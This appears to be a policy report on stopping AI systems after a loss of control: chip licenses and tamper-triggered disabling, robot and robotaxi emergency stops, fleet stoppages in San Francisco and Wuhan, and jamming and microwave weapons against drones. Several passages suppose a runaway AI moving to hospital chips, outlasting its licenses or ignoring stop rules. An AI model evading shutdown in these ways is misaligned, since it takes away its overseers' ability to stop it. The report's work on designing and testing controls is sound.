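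The design's main goal is to prevent a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a government that has the chips and doesn't mind getting caught. Petrie gives good reasons to think the design might meet the main goal, but they are all theoretical. Only a leading chip designer could put the circuits into a real AI chip, and none has announced that it will.

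### Chips that disable themselves

Some researchers want a chip to stop working permanently if anyone tries to remove its controls. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) calls for there to be no feasible way to bypass the check "without rendering the computing device permanently inoperable". A FlexHEG, or flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts an AI chip and a small supervising processor together in a sealed enclosure.

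The enclosure would erase the secret keys inside if someone tampered with it. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the enclosure could also blow many microscopic fuses, which would permanently disable the chip. The designers would keep this response separate from the supervising processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

That separation is wise, because otherwise a hacker might be able to destroy a country's AI chips over the internet. But it also prevents officials from using the tamper response to shut down a runaway AI system, and a system that attacked only through software would never trigger it. The role of tamper-triggered disabling is to protect another off-switch, such as an operating license that the supervising processor enforces.

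A chip doesn't always have to be destroyed when someone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say visible signs of tampering are enough when inspectors only want to check what a developer has already done. They recommend that tampering permanently disable the chip when the goal is to enforce promises about the future, since an owner could otherwise accept a limit on the chips and later break off the device that enforced it.

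*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets a lower standard. It supports regular authorization and chips that lock when someone tampers with them, with the aim of reducing the number of working smuggled chips without expecting perfect security. Stopping an AI system after a loss of control would require a stricter standard, because the few chips that kept working might be running that system.

False alarms could destroy working chips. If one chip in 1,000 destroyed itself by mistake each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about two a week. The FlexHEG design also allows several chips to share an enclosure, in which case one false alarm could destroy them all. Erasing a chip's keys instead would be milder, because the manufacturer might be able to inspect the chip and put it back into service.

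Companies already sell hardware security modules, devices that store secret keys and can erase them if someone breaks in. An AI chip is harder to protect this way. O'Gara and colleagues point out that AI chips use hundreds of watts, so their enclosure has to let heat out without leaving a way in for tools. A sealed enclosure would also keep out the technicians who replace broken parts. The sensors that detect tampering might also need a battery. Without one, someone could tamper with the chip while it was unplugged or in transit.

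The supervising processor could slow the chip, because everything entering or leaving the chip would have to pass through it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published measurements of the slowdown. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would normally tolerate about 1% to 2% in extra costs, or 5% if regulations required it.

### Slowing a chip down

A chip without a license could slow down instead of stopping. RAND's design, for example, would cut it to 1% of normal performance. O'Gara and colleagues add that designers could limit just one ability, such as moving data to memory.

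Slowing chips by mistake would do less harm to lawful users than shutting them off, because users could at least save their work. But slowing is also a weaker way to stop an AI system. At 1% speed, 3,200 chips can do about as much work as 32 chips at full speed, and 32 is the larger of Nvidia's two figures for the number of chips used to run a copy of Kimi K3. A system with only one server would become almost useless, but one with access to a large data center might still get a lot done.

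#### What Intel and Nvidia have sold

RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, a service that let customers pay to switch on extra features in processors they already owned. Intel offered one-time activation and a pay-per-use plan for its Xeon server processors. According to Intel's description, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Intel Preps Software Defined Xeon CPUs*, the owner's computer stored a key in the processor, which used it to check a signed token before turning on the feature.

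Al Ramiah and colleagues call On Demand a real-world precedent for licensing AI chips. It shows that a signed permission can control circuits in a server processor on general sale, but it controlled only optional extras, so the processor would still run without a license. Its customers also had little reason to attack a feature they had chosen to buy.

Intel seems to have abandoned On Demand. Shilov reports in Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Customers had objected to paying again to use circuits already in their processors. This reflects a marketing problem more than an engineering one, but an AI off-switch would be even harder to sell, because its main function is to stop the customer's chip.

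Nvidia does sell software that comes closer to slowing a chip remotely than to stopping it. Its virtual GPU software lets virtual machines, or simulated computers running on a real one, use a physical graphics chip (GPU). Nvidia's *vGPU FAQ* says that where software enforces the license, the GPU runs at full capacity for 20 minutes, then slows down if the virtual machine hasn't obtained a license.

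This is a way to collect fees. Customers can run the license server themselves, and for some uses Nvidia relies on the contract alone. Still, slowing a GPU for lack of a license is already an ordinary commercial practice, though nobody has shown that it would work against an owner or an AI system trying to prevent it.

### How long should a license last?

A chip cannot detect whether its new license is missing because officials withheld it or because someone cut a cable. A chip that can run for a week without contact will therefore also run for a week after officials decide to stop it.

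Suppose each chip renews its license halfway through, so that it always has at least half a license left, and that different chips renew at different times. If the issuer stopped renewing, the first chips would stop after half a license period and the last after a full one:

| License length | Longest outage that stops no chips | Time until the last chip stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
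| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 1 week |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days |

Hourly licenses might stop a system before it could copy itself very far. But if the issuer's computers failed for 31 minutes, lawful chips worldwide would start to shut down. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which would give people time to repair the network, send licenses by satellite, or carry them to the data center on a disk. O'Gara and colleagues leave the right length open.

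An issuer could give longer licenses to hospitals and other users who can't tolerate an interruption. But a runaway AI system could then keep running longer by moving to a hospital's chips.

The table applies to licenses that last for a fixed time. If a license instead allowed a fixed number of calculations, a chip busy only a tenth of the time could make a day's worth of calculations last ten days. The issuer would then find it hard to predict when lightly used chips would stop.

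Restarts could also remove the margin for network failures. In Petrie's embedded design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and each circuit then needs a license made for a new random number, so an owner couldn't store spare licenses in advance. If a storm knocked out both the power and the network, the chips would stay idle after the power came back, however long their old licenses had left. The firmware version handles this better because a chip could store unused licenses and use one to restart.

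Losing the signing keys would be worse than any network failure. The embedded design builds the matching public key into the chip's circuits, so the issuer couldn't replace it later. If every copy of the signing key were lost, the chips would use up their allowance and never work again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. The backups are necessary, but each one adds a place where the key could be stolen.

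Long licenses can occasionally cause trouble for lawful users too. NVIDIA (2025) describes virtual machines that shut down without returning their licenses, which then remain unavailable for seven days. A company that creates and discards many test machines can run out of licenses, and Nvidia's remedy is to shorten the license period. This exact problem wouldn't arise with AI chips, because each license would be for one particular chip, but an off-switch can still stop lawful work through poor license tracking, even without an attack or outage.

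### What tests would settle the question?

To test this, a manufacturer could put license firmware on a few hundred AI chips doing ordinary work, and the issuer could then stop renewing the licenses for half of them. The test would succeed if every chip in that half stopped on time, the others kept working, and the stopped chips recovered when new licenses arrived. If no manufacturer would help, O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with programmable chips, which outside researchers can configure themselves.

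Showing that false stops are rare would take a much larger trial. If 1,000 chips ran for 100 days without a false stop, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 100,000 chip-days. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about three false stops a day. If 10,000 chips ran for a year without one, the upper limit for the same site would fall to about one every 12 days.

Red teams should test software and hardware attacks separately. The software test is more important for guarding against a loss of control. Testers could give a strong AI model full control of the servers around the chips, on an isolated network, and see whether it can keep the chips running after their licenses expire. Even one success would be a very bad sign, because a software attack that works on one chip may work on all the others with almost no extra effort.

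The hardware test should measure how much it costs to unlock each chip after the red team has had some practice. Petrie's imagined opponent would spend $1 billion to unlock 10,000 chips, or $100,000 per chip. If unlocking a chip cost the red team more than buying a similar one without a switch, most criminals would just buy the other chip. If it cost only a few hundred dollars, the switch would do little to stop a determined owner, though it might still stop an AI system that couldn't reach the hardware.

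CNAS recommended a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of existing AI chips. A government could start with this prize now, because it needs no new hardware and a stop command implemented in firmware would depend on the same features.

### How soon could switches cover most chips?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. Suppose this growth continues, every new chip has a switch, and nobody retires an old one. Total AI computing power would then also grow 2.5-fold a year, and after T years the share of it on chips with a switch would be 1 − 2.5<sup>−T</sup>.

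| Years after the first chips with switches go on sale | Total computing (starting amount = 1) | Share with a switch | Amount without a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 84% | 1 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 94% | 1 |

The share of computing with a switch rises quickly, but the amount without one stays the same as on the first day. In practice, owners would retire some old chips, which would reduce that amount, but some manufacturers might never add switches. If those manufacturers supplied a tenth of new computing, coverage after three years would be 84% instead of 94%, and the amount without a switch would be about 2.5 times its original size.

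Chipmakers also have to design the switch first. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding such hardware to all leading AI chips would take one to four years. At the same growth rate, the stock of chips without switches would become 2.5 times as large during a one-year delay and 39 times as large during a four-year delay. Reaching 94% coverage would take four to seven years from the decision to start.

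Their own estimate is similar. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to make the old generation useless for frontier development, which brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started work in January 2027, that period would end between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centers that companies planned to build by 2030.

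With 94% coverage, it would be hard to train a frontier model on the remaining chips, but they could still run many copies of an existing one. On Epoch AI's lower estimate, even the stock of chips at the end of 2025 could run 375,000 copies of Kimi K3 at 32 chips each.

Reducing that number before the chips wear out would require changing chips that people already own. Petrie and Aarne suggest attaching separate devices to existing chips. This would be faster than redesigning the chips, but an owner might be able to disconnect the devices more easily. The firmware license would be even faster. If the owners of 70% of the end-2025 stock installed it, the other 30% could run about 112,500 copies.

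## Can robots and vehicles be stopped through their own controls?

People can usually stop one robot through its own controls, but stopping a whole fleet safely is much harder. In San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, large numbers of driverless taxis stopped in the road without anyone ordering them to. These accidents are the best evidence so far of what a deliberate fleet-wide stop might do to a city.

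The technology for stopping a single machine is much more mature than the technology for stopping a chip. Factories have used emergency stop buttons for decades, while operating licenses for AI chips have only been proposed.

### What an emergency stop does

Engineers sort stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power that drives the motors. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, gives the standard definitions, and the sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* adds which ones are allowed when someone is in danger:

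| Stop category | What happens | Allowed in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the power stays on | No |

In a Category 0 stop, every joint of a robot arm brakes as hard as it can, so the arm may swing away from its planned path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. A Category 1 stop is gentler and keeps the arm on its path until it is still, but the robot's controller has to do the braking. Designers therefore normally add a timer that cuts the power anyway, so a faulty controller can delay the stop only briefly.

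An emergency stop has to work even when the main controller has failed. On a typical factory robot, the button opens two separate circuits, in case one sticks, and dedicated safety hardware cuts the power to the motors regardless of what the program that plans the robot's movements is doing. People would want this independence if an AI system had taken over the robot, which is why some players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise asked for physical switches.

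But because the button stops only the motors, an AI system on the robot could still compute and communicate until someone disconnected the battery.

The button can also fail. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the default reliability for an emergency stop as "performance level c", which allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours. At that rate, about 2.6% of emergency stops would fail during a year of continuous operation, or around 260 in a fleet of 10,000 robots, if nobody tested and repaired them. The default is stricter for a protective stop, which halts the robot automatically when, for example, a person steps through a light beam. These levels mainly cover random failures of parts. A software flaw shared by every robot could disable far more than 260 emergency stops at once.

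### When cutting the power is dangerous

A robot arm bolted to the floor is usually in a safe state once its brakes are on and its power is off, but a walking robot may not be.

In 2025 a study group at IEEE, an engineering association, surveyed more than 160 models of humanoid robot, which averaged 163 centimeters in height and 66 kilograms in weight. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, warn that a humanoid can fall even with every joint locked, and could trap a small child or an elderly person underneath. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that a Category 0 stop could be more dangerous than the problem that prompted it, because a robot without power can't catch itself. Bivans is the chief technology officer of a company that sells robot safety systems, so he has an interest in more elaborate ones, but the study group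 reached much the same conclusion.

To stop safely, a humanoid robot may have to take another step, crouch or lie down, which requires working motors, sensors and balance software. This makes its off-switch harder to trust than a factory robot's emergency stop, which is trustworthy largely because it doesn't depend on such software. If officials thought an AI system had taken over a humanoid, they could hardly rely on that system to stop it safely.

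People shutting down a robot fleet could order a controlled stop, wait a few seconds, then cut the power to the motors, accepting that some robots would fall. This would be an easy decision in an empty warehouse, but it might not be in a crowded hospital ward unless a robot was already hurting people.

Bivans would rather have robots slow down or change course as conditions require, and rarely make a full emergency stop. That could well prevent accidents in ordinary use, but it would also put more software, and a link to a central controller, between a person and the motors. Manufacturers that adopt the idea should keep a simple power cut that works without the software or the link.

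A driverless car has a similar problem. It can stop in seconds, but a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard, and that a car should not meet it by pausing in a moving lane where a human driver wouldn't. Pulling over is often the safest way to stop, but it again requires the software that officials may no longer trust.

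Cutting power is most clearly dangerous for aircraft. If a four-rotor drone lost all power at 100 meters, it would hit the ground about four and a half seconds later, at up to 160 kilometers an hour. Many drones land or fly back to their starting point when they lose their radio link, but they need working controls to do it. According to a European Commission document, the 2006 edition of the emergency stop standard, ISO 13850, left out machines for which an emergency stop "would not lessen the risk", and an aircraft in flight fits that description.

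### What the standards cover

In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first full revision since 2011 of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for factory robots. The new version adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety (ISO, 2025). It also requires a "normal stop" for uses such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that this should discourage workers from using the emergency stop for routine purposes, and that the robot should stop without dropping what it is holding.

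In September 2026 the European Union recognized the new edition under its machinery law, so a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, so it doesn't cover robotaxis or humanoid robots in homes.

Prather and Keller found that the specialized robot standards don't fit humanoids because they are written for robots with a fixed or stable base. One American standard for mobile factory robots doesn't rule out legs, but it covers tipping only from a load that is too heavy or too far out. The standard for personal care robots requires "sufficient stability" and refers to tests for wheelchairs. Nobody had published a standard test of whether a humanoid can keep its balance during a safety stop.

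A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill part of this gap. ISO describes it as covering robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in June 2026, so the final version may be some time away. It will apply only in industrial workplaces and excludes road vehicles, aircraft and household robots, so robots used around the public will need another standard.

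### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis soon began to stop at intersections where the traffic lights had gone out.

The cars had power and could drive. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests eventually came faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road.

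Waymo counted 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a city hearing in March 2026. The company had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The authority also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted each stoppage as a separate car.

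A fairly small shortage of staff can produce a long queue. If remote workers can answer 70 requests a minute and the cars send 80, the queue grows by ten cars a minute and reaches 600 after an hour. Having 15% more staff would prevent it. Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to move them in a particular order.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's response supports that view. It eventually told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Waymo was able to stop the whole fleet in an orderly way, but it gave the order late, partly because it wanted passengers to finish their trips. The company also still had working computers and could reach its cars,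 which might not be true after a loss of control.

### Fleet stoppages in 2026

The stoppage in Wuhan was more sudden. On the evening of March 31, 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, halted on busy roads. Police began getting calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said that 100 or more cars had stopped.

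Gioino (2026) reports that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police said nobody was hurt, but the July article *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that several drivers ran into the backs of stopped vehicles. One passenger saw a message promising help within five minutes, waited ten, then pressed the door button and walked away, which a passenger on an elevated highway couldn't safely do.

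The July article attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a programmed stop. That is plausible, but police said only that they suspected a system failure, and Baidu had still not published the details by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

If the explanation is right, the cars stopped when they lost contact, as some designers of off-switches would want. It was also a false activation with serious consequences. Beijing suspended new robotaxi permits a few weeks later. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China had resumed them by late July. Apollo Go returned to some outer districts of Wuhan in August, after four months off the road.

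Waymo had smaller problems in San Francisco during the year. On the Fourth of July, some of its cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, the company paused its service during a storm after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A blackout, a lost connection, flat batteries and a flood each left cars stopped where they were in the way.

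### California's emergency rules

Since July 1, 2026, California has required companies with driverless cars to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the person who answers must be able to immobilize a car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

Officials can also send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which gives it two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid a specified area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says a company that violates the restriction could have its permit limited or suspended. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilized.

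These rules are sensible for a fire or a burst water main. They would be less useful in a blackout like the one in December 2025, because the two-minute limit covers only sending the direction, and the statute sets no deadline for cars to leave the area. If officials had closed a third of San Francisco, hundreds of cars would have had to drive out through the same dark intersections.

The rules are also a weak defense against a loss of control. The geofencing message goes to the company, whose computers pass it on to the cars. If an AI system had taken over those computers, police would have to stop the cars one by one. The law gives police and firefighters access to a car's manual override, if it has one, and they can use it to immobilize the car completely. This is a good backup, but it is slow. If 100 officers each needed 12 minutes per car, including travel, they would take more than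 an hour and a half to stop 800 cars, assuming the cars stayed still long enough to be reached.

The statute has a gap for heavy trucks because it exempts most commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its requirements for override access and a two-way voice link, and leaves the DMV to write rules for them. The DMV opened California's roads to driverless heavy trucks in April 2026, so it should make sure that police can stop these trucks without the company's help.

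### Tractors and buses

Manufacturers and dealers can already disable some vehicles remotely. In the best-known case, CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, a Ukrainian city that Russia had occupied that year. Some of it traveled more than 1,100 kilometers to Chechnya, where the people who received it found that the machines had been locked remotely. CNN's account came from an unnamed businessman, who thought the machines might still be worth something as spare parts.

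The case shows that a remote lock can work in a war, even against people who physically possess the machine. It was otherwise an easy case, because a parked harvester is already in a safe state and no onboard system was acting to keep it running. Locking thousands of tractors during a harvest could do serious damage even if every tractor stopped safely.

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, examined what manufacturers could access remotely on two electric buses. It tested the buses in a mine, where outside signals couldn't interfere. The Chinese manufacturer Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including the systems that control the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The other, an older bus from the Dutch company VDL, had no remote updates.

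Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and said Yutong could not drive the bus remotely. It also found that the bus could run offline, so an operator could remove the SIM card. That would protect Oslo from a foreign stop command, but it would also block legitimate stop commands and security updates.

### Robots that run without a network

If officials shut down a fleet's data center, they could lose the easiest way to tell the robots to stop, and any robots that compute on board could keep working.

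Robots and vehicles would eventually stop when their batteries ran out. Many humanoids run for only a few hours on a charge, so cutting the power to their charging stations could stop them the same day. A parked car with an 80-kilowatt-hour battery and computers that use 1 kilowatt could keep an AI system running for more than three days. A drone's battery may last less than an hour, but the drone could still hit something in that time.

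RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that very capable AI could create a systemic vulnerability if it controlled robots that move easily, have dexterous hands and carry their own computers. The paper suggests building robots for narrower jobs, requiring minimum security, and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. It also acknowledges that most restrictions would harm the economy, because the same abilities make robots useful.

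Manufacturers could reduce the danger by having a robot stop whenever it loses contact, but the trouble in Wuhan shows the risk of doing this crudely. China's response is a draft mandatory standard that, according to the July article, would instead require a driverless car to handle a lost connection using its own onboard system. This would probably have prevented much of the trouble there, but it would also make cars less dependent on a link that officials might want to cut.

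The two aims are compatible if a car that loses contact has to park somewhere safe and stay there until the connection returns. A long outage would then take the fleet off the road, but a brief loss of signal in a tunnel wouldn't matter. The car would also need a separate safety controller that cuts power to the motors after a set time without contact, in case the onboard AI ignored the rule. Cutting power is usually acceptable in a car, unlike in a drone, because even a car stopped in a bad place is better than one that nobody controls.

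### How a fleet-wide stop could be misused

A command that stops a whole fleet is dangerous if the wrong person uses it. Vermeer and colleagues include disabled cars among their threats because a traffic jam can keep emergency services away from an attack somewhere else. A mild version of this happened by accident in San Francisco, where firefighters on their way to a fire got stuck behind robotaxis. Someone who chose the time and place could do much more harm, and an official's mistaken order would have the same effect.

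The general case against built-in off-switches applies here, but a fleet operator can limit the harm in some ways that a chipmaker can't. For example, it could stop cars in groups. If 800 cars stopped in ten equal groups, two minutes apart, a dispatcher who saw a mistake after the first group stopped could keep the other 720 running. The last group would stop 18 minutes after the first, which would be too long if the cars were ramming people, so the operator would also need a faster command with stricter rules on who can use it.

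Police should also be able to move a stopped car without the company's help, because a jam is much less dangerous when the people on the scene can clear it.

### Field tests

Fleet operators could test fairly cheaply whether they can stop their machines safely. They should start with single machines on a closed site. Engineers would replace the main software with a version that ignores every stop command, then press the emergency stop. If the machine kept moving, its emergency stop would depend on the software it was supposed to override.

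Humanoids need many more trials, because they may stop safely while standing but fall while turning or carrying something. If a robot stopped 300 times in different positions without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as about 1%. If 10,000 robots stopped at once, up to about 100 could fall. A manufacturer that wanted to sell to hospitals should therefore probably run several thousand trials.

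Next, a company would stop 100 or more vehicles at once, in a closed district or on real streets before dawn. Observers would record how long the last vehicle took to stop, how many vehicles blocked a lane, and whether a fire engine could get through. They would repeat the test with the mobile network off, with the company's data center unreachable, and with only a tenth of the usual remote staff. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers much the same conditions. The company should also test the restart, since a fleet that can't get moving again will block the streets even if it stopped in an orderly way.

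California's officials can try part of this without new legislation. Once they tell a company that they want to send geofencing messages, it has 30 business days to give them what they need to do so. They could then close a few blocks at four in the morning, without telling the company which night, and time how long the last car takes to leave.

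## Can microwave weapons and jamming stop drones and robots?

High-power microwave weapons can bring down small drones at short range, sometimes dozens at once, even if the drones no longer respond to their owner's commands. Jamming is cheaper and far more common, but it works only on machines that depend on radio signals, which a robot with its AI on board may not need. There seem to be no published trials of microwave weapons against ground robots.

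Police or soldiers would need a microwave weapon or jammer if a machine ignored its stop command and nobody could safely get close enough to press its emergency stop or disconnect its battery.

### How they differ

A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out the signals a machine receives. It can cut the link to a pilot or control center, or stop the machine from using satellite navigation. Spoofing sends false navigation signals so that the machine miscalculates its position. Neither method damages the machine's computer or motors, and the machine may continue its task once the jammer is off.

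A microwave weapon attacks the electronics directly. Wires and the metal tracks on circuit boards pick up energy from the beam, which drives unwanted currents through the circuits. Like a nuclear pulse, these currents can disrupt the electronics temporarily or damage them permanently, but a microwave beam affects a much smaller area.

A microwave beam can work on a machine that isn't receiving any radio signals, because it doesn't rely on the machine's own receiver. In *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, DE&S, the British defense ministry's procurement arm, describes its experimental weapon as effective against threats that electronic warfare cannot jam.

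### What Ukraine shows about jamming

The war in Ukraine has tested jamming on a large scale. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year. The pilot of an FPV drone steers by live video from its camera. With an ordinary radio-controlled model, a jammer can spoil an attack by cutting either the video or the control signal.

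It is hard to measure reliably how often jamming works, because a pilot whose screen goes blank may not know whether a jammer, a hill or a loose wire was responsible. Any figure would also soon be out of date. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a survey of the fighting in 2024 by the British research institute RUSI, describes both armies as constantly adapting to gain an advantage.

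The most important adaptation for a shutdown is the drone that doesn't use radio. A fiber-optic drone unwinds a long, thin cable as it flies, and its video and commands travel through the cable. Epirus (2026), a California company that makes a microwave weapon called Leonidas, reports that such drones are used daily in Ukraine for attacks and reconnaissance. It quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, as saying that Russia's have a range of 31 miles. It also quotes a US Army analysis that found fiber-optic drones "extremely difficult to detect and target". Epirus has a commercial interest in the failure of jamming, but neither side's jammers can block a signal that travels through a fiber-optic cable.

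A cable is heavy, can snag or break, and still needs a pilot at the other end. Onboard software avoids these problems. On some drones, the pilot chooses a target and the software steers over the last stretch, where jamming is often strongest.

Suppose a jammer stops 70% of radio-controlled drones and none of the others. If all 100 drones in an attack are radio-controlled, 30 get through. If only half are, 65 get through, even though the jammer still stops 70% of the radio-controlled ones.

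If people lost control of an AI, the effect of jamming would depend mainly on where the AI was running. If it was in a data center and steering robots by radio, jamming would cut it off from the robots, but jamming wouldn't stop a robot that carried its own AI. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the agents that had taken over machines didn't communicate, so a jammer would have had almost no signals to block.

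Jamming could also make things worse by blocking the owner's stop command. Officials should normally try that command before they switch on a jammer.

### The public microwave trials

Epirus, the British Army and the US Army have all reported successful trials against drones:

| Trial | Who ran it | Published result | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales, announced in April 2025 | British Army and defense ministry | More than 100 drones immobilized | Up to 1 km |
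| Philippines, April 2025 | US Army | Drone swarms defeated, no numbers | None |
| Indiana, August 2025 | Epirus | 61 of 61 drones disabled | None |
| US government test site, December 2025 | Epirus | One fiber-optic drone disabled | None |
| New Mexico, June 2026 | US military | 12 of 12 drones brought down | None |

None of the organizers reported whether the drones had extra protection against microwaves. This is a serious omission, because an opponent who expected a microwave weapon would have reason to add it.

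#### The Epirus demonstration

The Indiana event is the best documented. Epirus (2025) invited officials from the US government and nine allied countries to Camp Atterbury, where Leonidas faced drones in five scenarios. In one, an audience member chose which of two neighboring drones to hit, and the other kept flying until the operators targeted it too. In another, the weapon dropped a drone into a safe zone marked out beforehand. In the finale, a single pulse disabled 49 quadcopters. Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), written by the only journalist there, also describes the finale.

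Epirus describes only seven separate engagements behind the perfect score against 61 drones, and seven successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 35%. One pulse downed 49 of the drones, so together those 49 provide little more evidence of reliability than one drone would. If all 61 had been independent tests, the true failure rate would probably be below 5%.

Epirus also organized the event, which it "optimized for in-person viewing". It said the two types of drone in the swarm were representative of real threats, but did not identify the drones. However, the weapon was a first-generation model from 2022, and the company expects its newer version to have more than twice the range.

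#### The military trials

In the British trial, soldiers from 106 Regiment Royal Artillery brought down two drone swarms in a single engagement, using a weapon built by a consortium led by Thales UK. Rozouvan reports in *UK radio frequency directed energy weapon downs first UAV swarm in test* that the trial was the British Army's largest exercise against drone swarms up to then. The ministry has not published how many drones took part, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. It claims a range of 1 kilometer for the weapon, but these drones may have fallen at a different distance. Sergeant Mayers, the first British soldier to bring down drones this way, thought the weapon would be a great asset "with improvements on range and power".

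The US Army took its version to the Philippines for its first test in a tropical climate. In *US Army, Philippine Air Force test counter-drone systems at Balikatan 2025*, Sandall (2025) quotes the battery commander as saying that soldiers had defeated swarms "using layered effects". The layers included a second system that can also disable drones, so the result doesn't show what the microwaves achieved alone. The Army sent the data to the office that manages the weapon's development, which makes sense for improving the weapon but isn't an independent review.

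*The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026) reports the June 2026 result. Operators at White Sands Missile Range fired an Army prototype derived from Leonidas at the 12 drones during a visit by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Because this was a demonstration for the defense secretary, it was unlikely to reveal the weapon's failures.

Better evidence may exist in secret. *Army Directed Energy Weapons, and More from CRS* (Federation of American Scientists, 2018) quotes the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, as finding that most American microwave programs were classified, which made outside examination "problematic". Judging by what the armies have released since, that is still largely true.

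### From trials to everyday use

Microwave weapons appear to have no confirmed use in combat. The closest they have come to regular use is a one-year pilot program at US military bases. On October 5, 2026, the Pentagon named the four weapons it would try (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). Leonidas is a microwave weapon, and the other three are lasers. Service members will operate them, and the Pentagon expected to start before the end of the year. DroneXL (2026) reports that a live-fire competition was due in December.

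The program should produce better evidence than a demonstration for invited guests, because ordinary crews will have to keep the weapons working for months. It will also record what the weapons cost. DE&S says the British weapon costs only pence per shot, but Scanlon reports that Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs the American program, is skeptical of judging such weapons by price per shot alone. His skepticism seems right. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *US Army-developed HPM tested in June 2026, official says* that the US Army's most recent pair of Epirus weapons cost $43.55 million. If each weapon fired 10,000 times in its life, the purchase price alone would be more than $2,000 per shot.

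The Army has been hesitant. It bought four prototypes and then those two, to protect fixed sites from swarms of drones weighing up to about 55 pounds each. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC) System* (2026) reported in April that the Army planned to buy no more of them and apparently would not develop them beyond prototypes.

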